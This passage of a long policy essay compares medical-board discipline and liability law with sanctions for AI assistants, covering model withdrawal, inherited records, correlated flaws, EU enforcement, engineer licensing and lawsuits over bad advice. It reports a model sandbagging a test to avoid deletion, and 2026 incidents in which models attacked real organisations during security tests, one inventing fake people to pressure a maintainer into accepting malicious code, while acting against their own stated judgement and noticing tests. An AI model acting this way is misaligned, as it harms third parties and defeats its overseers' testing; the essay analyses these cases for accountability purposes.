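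Accreditation would also have to cover professional knowledge. An expert in machine learning can find that a medical assistant's training rewarded long conversations, but may not notice that the assistant never asks about kidney disease before discussing a painkiller. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists where it lacks expertise. For a medical assistant, those specialists would have to include practising doctors. Utah left practising doctors off the board that supervised its prescription pilot.

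## Discipline: what sanctions do to a model and its makers

An audit can establish that an assistant misled its users, but the finding protects nobody until someone acts on it. A medical board's strongest sanction is to revoke a doctor's licence, which protects patients by barring the doctor from treating them. Revocation may also deter other doctors, and it shows the injured patient that the profession condemns what happened. It also gives a doctor who wants the licence back a reason to reform.

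One sanction can do all of this because the person who committed the breach also poses the danger, fears the penalty and can learn from it. When an AI assistant gives bad advice, the danger may lie in the model, but the company loses money and decides what the next model will be like.

### What withdrawing a model achieves

Withdrawing a model can remove the danger more thoroughly than striking off a doctor. A doctor barred in one state may apply to another, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch off every copy. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them. Withdrawal also doesn't remove dangers that come from outside the model. If a bank instructs an assistant to steer customers towards expensive loans, it can give the same instructions to the replacement.

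Retraining is the closest equivalent to reform. A doctor may sit through a course the board orders and change nothing, while retraining acts directly on a model's dispositions, and the developer can run the same test before and after. But the change may not carry over to situations the training left out, and a model that can detect the test may pass it without having changed much.

Deterrence is the hardest function of discipline to transfer to AI models. A threat works on someone who knows about it, wants to avoid the penalty and can choose accordingly. When a regulator withdraws one model, the weights of other models won't reflect the case unless a developer trains them on an account of it. Models can respond to threats they read about, as when the model that IAPS described deliberately failed a test to avoid deletion. But that model hid an ability its testers wanted to measure, and a threat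 of withdrawal could equally encourage a model to hide a breach. Human professionals have the same incentive, but a developer doesn't need to threaten a model because it can change the dispositions that led to the breach.

Deterrence therefore has to target the company. In the deterrence condition, S is what the sanction costs the company. A withdrawal is expensive if the model is a new flagship, but costs almost nothing if the developer was about to replace it. A regulator that wants to deter as well as protect would often have to add a fine.

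### Blame and the case for punishing AI

People who suffer serious harm usually want to see a culprit punished. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that when a robot causes the harm, there will often be no one to punish, because a robot is not a suitable target for blame and its makers may have done nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. He thought this gap might lead people to pick a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law, but it might also give society an opportunity to rely less on retribution.

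In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered punishing an AI system when it does something that would be a crime for a person and no human behind it is criminally responsible. Punishment could deter the people who develop and use such systems, and a conviction would publicly condemn the harm. One objection is that software has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch reply that the law already convicts companies by attributing employees' states of mind to them, and that some offences require no guilty mind.

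They still conclude that the law should not punish AI systems, because doing so would require radical legal changes and could have significant drawbacks. In their view, modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with broader civil liability, would deal with the problem better.

This conclusion seems right for AI assistants. Punishing a model can deter only the people who would lose a valuable system, and a fine affects them more directly. The benefit of public condemnation is also doubtful. If a bank's assistant steers a borrower into a bad loan, the borrower may be glad to see the assistant shut down, but convicting the model could help the bank by letting it blame the breach on a product it has since dropped. Danaher's gap remains for harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented. In many cases of bad advice, though, somebody chose the training objective, the deployer's instructions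 or the release date, and investigators can ask whether that choice was careless.

### The investigations of 2026

The nearest thing so far to a disciplinary inquiry into AI models concerned hacking rather than advice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to involve only simulated targets, and the models had been told there was no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left one open.

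Days later, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed an incident in its own testing. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge. In 10 of them, a model acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

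Investigators can return an AI model to a point just before the breach, change one fact, and see whether it acts differently, which no medical board can do with a doctor. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. If a sincere mistake had caused the attack, better evidence that the targets were real should have stopped it. Such evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but only unambiguous evidence meaningfully changed what it did. In July, Anthropic had said that its models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It now thinks that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

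*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes similar replays run at the institute. The researchers edited the model's notes in up to 16 places to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every replay they observed, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, though for three of them this depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

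Disciplinary bodies normally give weight to a professional's own explanation, but the replays suggest that a model's explanation is poor evidence, and that its opinion of an action does not reliably predict whether it will take that action. An assistant could correctly explain why advisers must disclose commissions and then fail to disclose one. Replays are better evidence, but some models notice that they are simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their study because it too often suspected a simulation.

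These inquiries went deeper than most investigations of complaints against doctors or lawyers, but neither was independent. Anthropic was investigating its own products. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a fourth incident, which the company found after assembling material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The institute was investigating a test it had designed, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off safeguards. In some runs, faulty instructions also misled the model into treating the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. The institute admitted these faults publicly.

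Anthropic and the UK AISI shared their findings while they worked, and published separate reports on the institute's incident on 23 October. Anthropic's report is *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For its own four incidents, Anthropic gave METR wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. The institute is also sharing its records with METR for an independent review.

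A Massachusetts lawyer under investigation answers to a separate board and cannot refuse to take part. None of the investigators of these incidents could sanction Anthropic, and the company could decide whether the UK AI Security Institute tested its next model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic released that model without giving it to the institute, which it had never done before. Anthropic had paused some outside security tests after the incidents, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, so caution may explain the decision as well as a wish to avoid scrutiny does. The institute later tested an early version of Mythos 5.2.

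### Whether a successor inherits the record

Anthropic also tested two newer models in a simulated version of one of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 should count as the same practitioner after retraining or as a new one with a clean record.

A doctor's record helps predict what she will do next and identifies who is responsible for what she did before. How well a model's record predicts its behavior depends on how closely its new weights, instructions and tools resemble the old ones. The companies remain responsible for what the model did before, whatever changes they make to it.

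No single label serves both purposes. If a regulator attached the record to the exact weights, the developer could erase it with a trivial update. The developer could escape a record attached to the product's name by renaming the product, or the record could unfairly count against a later model that shares only its predecessor's name. If the record were attached only to the developer, a clinic could not tell from it which of the developer's models to avoid.

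The 2026 incidents give some reason to treat a developer's models as a family. Anthropic's four cases involved four different models, and the company could not find a single root cause in their training. If the cause of a fault is unknown, nobody can be confident that the next model lacks it. It would be reasonable for a successor to inherit every unresolved finding against earlier models in its family until the developer shows that the fault is gone. The developer would keep a permanent record of all such findings, similar to the National Practitioner Data Bank's records on doctors but open to the public. A deployer would need its own record for faults in its instructions or contracts, because these can persist when the model changes.

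It is difficult to show that a fault has gone. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behave better. Anthropic thinks changes in training helped, while Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that awareness of being tested explains part of the improvement. In their replays, the later Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. A regulator should therefore not clear a record on test results alone. For an assistant that gives advice, it could also require a clean sample of real conversations on the subject where the fault appeared.

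### When every copy shares a flaw

Suppose a million people each consult an adviser, and each has a 0.1% chance of being harmed. The expected number harmed is 1,000 whether they consult many separate doctors or copies of one model, but the actual number can vary far more with copies of one model.

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation (roughly, how far the total tends to be from the expected number) is

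√(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

The total will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100. At the other extreme, a single flaw determines what happens to everyone. There is then a 99.9% chance that nobody comes to harm and a 0.1% chance that all million users do, and the standard deviation is

1,000,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 31,600

Real models lie between these extremes, since most flaws affect only some kinds of question. But even a correlation of 0.01 between any two users' outcomes raises the standard deviation to about 3,160, a hundred times the figure for independent errors.

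Professional discipline depends on a fairly steady flow of individual failures, which produce complaints a board can learn from. A model whose copies all share a flaw might have an excellent record until circumstances exposed it. If the recommended dose of a common drug changed overnight, every copy that relied on its old training would start getting the dose wrong at once. A year without complaints is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for one model than for a thousand doctors.

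The advantage of shared weights is that a single correction reaches every copy. If a thousand doctors misunderstand a drug interaction, someone has to reach each of them, and some will not read the notice. Suppose the million users in the worst case consult the model evenly over 100 days. If the developer corrects the flaw after one day, 10,000 people are harmed instead of a million. Finding a shared flaw a day earlier may therefore protect more people than any penalty imposed a year later. A bad correction also reaches every copy, so a developer should normally test each correction on a small share of users first.

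### Suspending a model that people depend on

In June 2026, the US government in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Fortune (2026) reports that the order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone. Its less powerful models remained available.

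According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the order followed a warning from Amazon about a way around the safeguards on Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written reasons. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return on 1 July.

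The order was a fast and effective way to remove a suspected danger, but it was much less satisfactory as discipline, because the company had broken no published standard and the government held no hearing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary licensing system that acts after the fact, and suggests that the administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic played a part. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

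A written framework followed, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the administration reportedly finalised it in early August and declined to publish it. Secrecy weakens deterrence because a company can adjust its conduct to a known rule, but the main lesson it can draw from a secret one is to stay on good terms with the government.

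The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and users could fall back on older models. Suspending an assistant that many people rely on for advice could do more damage. Patients of a suspended doctor can usually see a colleague, but when a regulator suspends a model, all its users need a substitute on the same day, and so does every clinic or bank that has built a product on it. These organizations then have to choose between closing the service and switching to a model they have not tested for the purpose.

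Suspending a model can do more harm than leaving it in use. Suppose that a million people a day ask a model medical questions and that a flaw harms 0.1% of them, or 1,000 a day. If a regulator suspends the model, a fifth of the million find no other advice, and 1% of that group come to harm as a result. The suspension then harms 2,000 people a day, twice as many as the flaw did. These numbers are invented, and a more serious flaw or better substitutes would reverse the result. But a regulator has to estimate both harms, and hardly anyone measures what happens to people who lose access to an assistant.

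Partial measures will often be better than suspending a model completely. A regulator could stop an assistant from advising on the affected subject, require the developer to restore the previous version, or give deployers a few weeks to switch. Medical boards likewise restrict some doctors' licences instead of revoking them. Suspension also becomes a less credible threat as more people depend on a model, so the companies whose mistakes would affect the most people may have the least reason to fear it. Fines don't have this problem, because a company can pay one while its service continues.

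### European enforcement and the duty to report

The European Union's AI Act sets transparency rules for companies behind general-purpose models, and also requires those behind the most capable models to follow rules on reducing risk. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission's AI Office has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and that fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

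The first test of these powers concerns the summer's hacking incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Stanciuc writes that formal investigations could open in December or January, although a Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

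The companies could make a serious legal argument that the Act doesn't cover their incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The people who described the Commission's plans to Bloomberg thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption applies, a regulator could act on misconduct in a released product but not on the tests that gave the first warning of it.

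A fine of 3% of yearly sales is large enough to matter. In the earlier example, steering worth $10 million required a sanction of more than $200 million, and the maximum fine exceeds $200 million for any company with yearly sales above about $6.7 billion. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not include a duty of loyalty, so secretly favouring a lender would not necessarily break them.

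Regulators can impose sanctions only for incidents they know about, but an AI company can search its own records for incidents, as Anthropic did. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system causes, even indirectly, so fatally bad medical advice could qualify, though disloyal financial advice probably would not. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it focuses on catastrophic risks. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, which studies law and AI, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that the United States needs mandatory reporting and the power to investigate.

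Extending that duty to advice would require a threshold, since no regulator could read a report about every wrong answer. A regulator could require a report when a company finds the same harmful error in many conversations, or learns that its assistant favoured a paying partner without disclosure. Reporting can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic might have searched fewer than 481 million records if every incident it found had brought a fine. American aviation deals with this problem by waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report many kinds of unintentional violation. A similar rule for AI companies could reduce the sanction for incidents they report promptly and increase it for incidents they conceal.

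### Licensing engineers

Some proposals would discipline the people who build AI systems. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2023) argues that AI engineers should need a licence, as doctors do. Engineers would have to meet academic requirements and follow codes of conduct that independent bodies of engineers write and update. A professional board could fine them or suspend their licences, and courts would judge engineers' decisions by a malpractice standard.

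Sharma's best argument is that licensing would help AI engineers resist pressure from their employers. A hospital that wants to cut its budget cannot order its physicians to commit malpractice. An AI engineer whose manager wants to skip a safety check has no comparable protection, but a licensed one could refuse by pointing to a rule that binds the whole profession. The company would also have reason to give way, because overruling the engineer would expose it to liability. In the deterrence condition, the proposal is meant to raise c, the harm a breach does to someone's conscience and professional standing, among people who can affect every copy of a model.

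She answers several objections. Some critics think AI engineering is too young to have standards. She replies that professions begin with crude minimum rules and improve them, and that some useful practices already exist, such as trying to make a system fail before its release. Others say that boards and executives make the important decisions. She responds that they need engineers to tell them what they can safely build. Some engineers fear ruinous lawsuits. She points out that employers would probably pay for their insurance, and that a professional standard would protect anyone who had followed accepted practice.

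The weakness of a standard based on custom is that it also protects careless habits everyone shares, as Frakes and Jena explain in the case of malpractice law. The UK AI Security Institute said it had been common practice to give the most capable models internet access and switch off their safeguards when testing them. An engineer who set up the July test that way might well have met the profession's standard of care.

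It would also be hard to identify the responsible engineer, because models are trained by large teams, whereas a particular operation is performed by one surgeon. Even with full access to its own records, Anthropic could not trace its models' biased reasoning to one cause. Sharma expects that a duty to document decisions would help injured people prove where development went wrong. Such records would help if an engineer had ignored a failed test, but much less if the fault came from thousands of individually reasonable choices.

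In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) sees the appeal of licensing them but doubts it is feasible. Commenters on his post objected that the field changes too fast for an agreed curriculum, that a closed profession would serve its own members, and that anyone can download a model made in another country. The record of American licensing boards supports the second objection. The third is less of a problem for assistants that companies sell to the public, because a regulator can reach the seller.

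Jacob Turner and Tristan Goodman, writing in the Law Gazette, have a more practical answer to who would need a licence. They would regulate anyone who develops AI systems "in the course of business", whatever their job title or degree, as British financial regulation covers people who perform certain functions. They would also regulate employers, so that responsibility did not rest on individuals alone.

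### Naming a responsible executive

A narrower option is to hold one senior person at each company responsible. Since 2016, each senior manager at a British bank has had a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area they were responsible for. In 2023, a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over his supervision of a supplier before a disastrous change of computer systems in 2018. A bank that builds an AI debt adviser on another company's model depends on a supplier in much the same way.

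The law could require an executive of the company that deploys an AI assistant to certify each year that the company has disclosed every payment that could influence the assistant's advice, given the auditor a complete list of contracts, and reported the incidents it knows about. An executive of the developer could certify what the company rewarded in training. Neither executive could escape responsibility by replacing the model.

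The named person could become a scapegoat for a failure they could not have prevented, a risk Danaher identified. Limiting the duty to reasonable steps reduces that risk, but it also lets some executives defend themselves with paperwork. An executive who can only sign forms cannot prevent much, so the duty would have to come with real authority, including the power to stop a release or switch off part of the assistant.

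## Liability and insurance

When a company is fined, the money usually goes to the state, so users harmed by following bad advice normally have to sue to recover anything. What they must prove depends on the kind of claim they bring.

In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California over her death. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The legal differences are easier to see in a simpler hypothetical case. A health app's assistant tells a patient she can stop her anti-seizure drug over ten days, although neurologists usually reduce such drugs over weeks or months. She follows the schedule, has a seizure on the stairs and breaks her hip.

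### Four ways to sue

In American law, the patient has four main claims to consider.

| Claim | What she must prove about the company | What she need not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It owed her a duty and did not take reasonable care | That it broke a professional custom |
| Professional malpractice | It acted as a professional and fell below the profession's customary care | That a jury would find the custom itself reasonable |
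| Strict product liability | The assistant is a product and was defective | That the company was careless |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | It had undertaken to act in her interest and let another interest interfere | That she lost anything, if she claims only the company's profit |

For the first three, she must also prove that the carelessness or the defect caused her injury.

A negligence claim requires proof that the company was careless. One wrong answer is not enough, because even a carefully built model makes mistakes. The patient would need to learn whether anyone had tested the assistant on questions about stopping medicines, and whether earlier users had complained. A Canadian tribunal decided a simpler case in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its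 own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages. American courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses through negligence, so a victim of bad tax advice may have a weaker claim than the patient with the broken hip.

In a malpractice claim, the court would first have to decide which profession's standards apply. If it holds the assistant to a neurologist's standards, any neurologist can testify that ten days was far too short. If it applies the standards of the engineers who built the assistant, the expert has to testify about how developers customarily test medical answers, which is much harder to establish.

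Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, but still has to prove that the product was defective. In many states, proving a design defect requires showing that a reasonable alternative design existed. The patient might argue that the assistant should have asked for her dose and seizure history before proposing any schedule. The company would reply that such a check makes the product worse in other ways. The court would then weigh much the same evidence as in a negligence case.

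The fiduciary claim probably fails on these facts, because the schedule resulted from carelessness, not disloyalty. It would be the strongest of the four claims if the maker of a competing drug had paid the company to encourage patients to switch.

### When a profession's customs should set the standard

In ordinary negligence cases, a jury may decide that a whole industry's habits are unreasonable. In malpractice cases it generally may not, and can only ask whether the defendant departed from them. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, argues that courts should defer to custom in this way only when three conditions hold:

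1. Practitioners have to rely on judgement because the science of their field is uncertain.
2. Serious harm is therefore unavoidable, even when practitioners are competent.
3. The service is vital to society even though it sometimes does harm.

Surgery meets all three. Even good surgeons lose patients, and a jury that sees only the death will be tempted to blame the surgeon. If juries were free to do that, too few people might be willing to operate. Choi stresses that the customary standard is neither higher nor lower than ordinary care, and that it doesn't depend on licences, degrees or prestige. It also allows a doctor to follow a respectable minority school of thought.

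He finds that in 2024 AI development only partly met the conditions. Developers choose a network's structure and training settings largely by trial and error, which calls for judgement. But much of the remaining work follows established mathematics, and testers can measure a model's errors on a sample of cases more meaningfully than for conventional software. Harm is unavoidable. The third condition was met least, because most people could still manage without AI.

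Choi therefore recommends strict liability for now and compares AI to early aviation. In 1938 an influential American summary of tort law classified flying as "ultrahazardous". Pilots could not control aircraft as reliably as drivers controlled cars, crashes did serious damage, and flying was neither common nor essential. Strict liability faded as air travel became safe and ordinary. Choi expects courts to eventually hold AI developers to ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on basic standards, and to the malpractice standard where they do not.

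The third condition already looks different. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) cites a 2025 Rutgers study in which 74% of New Jersey residents reported having used AI tools. Using a tool doesn't mean depending on it, but someone without a doctor may already depend on an assistant.

AI development still does not seem to have customs settled enough for courts to adopt. Choi describes training as finding a pattern that already exists in the data, which fits a tumour detector well. The developer of an assistant must also decide which answers deserve high scores, and there is no agreed way to measure whether those decisions were right. That strengthens the case that developers exercise professional judgement, but it leaves courts with little agreed practice to enforce. Very few companies train the leading models, so if courts adopted their customs,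 these companies would set the standard for their own lawsuits. For health advice, courts could instead use doctors' customs, which concern the advice itself and were developed by thousands of independent practitioners.

### Products, services and speech

Strict liability generally applies only to products. American courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as a service.

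The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app, and she sued the company and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations.

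The companies also argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output. Conway replied that they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Futurism. Her ruling came early in the case and left room for the argument to return. The free-speech group FIRE urged a higher court to consider the question immediately in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the parties settled in early 2026 before it was resolved. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court had not reached the merits and that the product question remained open.

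Conway's distinction helps people who complain about an app's features more than people who received a wrong answer. Posing as a human lover and failing to check a child's age are part of an app's design, but the epilepsy patient's complaint is about what the assistant told her. An older American case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), shows the difficulty with such a complaint. Two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

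A personal schedule for reducing a drug dose is more like a chart than an encyclopedia, because the patient is meant to follow it step by step. A general explanation of how epilepsy drugs work is more like an encyclopedia. One assistant can provide both, so courts may have to classify individual uses of an assistant rather than the assistant as a whole.

The companies might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet platforms from liability for content their users post. This defence fits AI assistants poorly because the model writes the answer itself.

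### The cases now in court

*Raine v. OpenAI* could have more influence than *Garcia* because it is part of a large group of similar suits. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed it in San Francisco in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the parents allege that ChatGPT validated the boy's suicidal thoughts and gave him technical information about methods.

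In February 2026 a California court assigned twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, to a single proceeding. Plaintiffs' lawyers filed four more in October and expect them to join it, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). A related federal case about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is going ahead separately. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to pause it because the state case centres on the mother's death and might not resolve the claims about his own death.

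Most of these suits are about suicide, violence or dependence, but some concern advice that people would usually seek from a professional. In July 2026 a Florida pastor alleged that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often combined with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). His case and the epilepsy case could test whether the reasoning in *Garcia* extends to wrong answers.

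Plaintiffs may be able to win without a court treating an AI assistant as a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court had declined to extend product liability to social media. But negligence requires a duty to the injured person, and companies also dispute that they have one. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A duty to the user is much easier to establish than a duty to a stranger.

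States have also begun to sue. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 (Rinkerman 2026). Eight more states followed on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and they cite dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice among the harms. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states also object to the company's claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". A state that challenges a company's marketing can often avoid proving exactly how one answer injured one person.

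### New Jersey's bill and the European directive

New Jersey may settle the product question by statute. Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026, would classify chatbots, including general-purpose ones such as Claude and ChatGPT, as consumer products. Providers would have a duty to ensure that using a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user", and could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill also covers businesses that distribute a chatbot someone else developed, so a clinic could not simply refer an injured patient to the developer. According to Giella, a first committee approved the bill 5–1, with one abstention, and it was before the Appropriations Committee in mid-November.

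Read literally, that duty to prevent injury goes further than ordinary product liability. A drug can injure a patient without being defective, because even correct treatment can have side effects. If an assistant correctly recommends a standard painkiller and the user has a rare allergic reaction, the duty might make the assistant's provider pay. Courts could avoid this by requiring a defect, but it would be better for the legislature to put that requirement in the statute.

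The bill would also generally limit the storage of conversations to two years. This would protect users' privacy, but it could destroy evidence needed by someone whose injury from bad advice appears later. A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation for specified harms and give companies a defence if they had made reasonable efforts to prevent those harms.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes a federal duty of care instead. Developers and deployers would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. This standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability, but a court would have the company's published tests as evidence of what it could foresee.

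The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. A court can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Developers can also be liable for defects caused by later updates under their control.

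Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. If a state is late, its injured users generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a borrower whom an assistant steers into an expensive loan cannot claim under it. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

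Even for health advice, the directive may not cover an assistant's errors. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who had a toxic reaction sued the publisher. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was separate from the physical paper. Under the new directive, information as such is still not a product, so a claimant will have to argue that an assistant's wrong schedule is a malfunction of the software and not just inaccurate information. This argument is stronger than it would be for a newspaper, because the software itself produced the schedule.

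### What a disclaimer can exclude

Companies' terms put much of the risk on the user, and some cap the company's total liability at about $100. The terms can serve as a waiver, in which the user agrees to give up a claim, or as a warning, which may make it unreasonable for the user to rely on an answer.

Waivers work best for financial losses and for claims under the contract itself. American courts are much less willing to let a company exclude liability for injuries from a defective consumer product, or for gross negligence. Choi notes that malpractice claims also survive a waiver. The choice between the four claims therefore matters in practice, because the cap that defeats a $5,000 claim for bad tax advice may not block a claim by the patient with the broken hip. The European directive forbids companies from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability under it. A waiver also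 cannot bind people who never agreed to it, such as Soelberg's mother.

Warnings can help defeat a claim even when no waiver applies. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI argued that the journalist knew the claim was false and that its terms warned users that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable" (Ballard Spahr (2024) summarises the motion). A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of such warnings. But the journalist had not believed the answer. A patient who believes a false answer from an app advertised as a health adviser has a stronger case, because the company has encouraged the reliance it warns against.

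Contract terms can also weaken claims without excluding them. Many consumer contracts require private arbitration and bar customers from suing as a group. The user still has a legal claim but may find it too expensive to pursue.

### Dividing the bill

The law already divides responsibility when a human professional uses an AI tool. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) describes three layers: the professional answers for malpractice and disloyalty, the firm for its supervision and policies, and the toolmaker for defects. If a neurologist copies the ten-day schedule from an AI tool without checking it, the patient can sue her for accepting advice that a competent neurologist would have rejected. The clinic may have to pay as her employer, and the developer may have to contribute if the tool was defective.

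How much the patient receives also depends on whether one party can be made to pay another's share. Suppose a court awards her $1 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the neurologist, 30% to the clinic and 50% to the developer, which is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, she gets $500,000. Under joint liability, she can collect the whole $1 million from the clinic, which then bears the developer's share as well. Joint liability protects patients better and gives clinics a strong reason to buy from developers that can pay damages or are insured.

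The layers depend on the professional having time to exercise judgement. ZwillGen describes an adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 accounts managed by an AI system. She cannot think about any particular decision, so holding her responsible would punish her for a design she probably did not choose. Responsibility should then move to the firm that set her workload and the developer that sold the system for unsupervised use. But "a safe and functional product is not necessarily a loyal one", so if the developer's only duty is to avoid defects, the client loses the one party who owed them loyalty.

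ZwillGen suggests that lawmakers could define "defect" to include designs that foreseeably produce disloyal advice, but worries that this would reduce a relationship of trust to a compliance checklist. The larger problem is that product liability generally does not cover purely financial harm, the usual result of disloyal advice. A broader definition would achieve little unless product liability also covered that harm.

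### How insurance can impose standards

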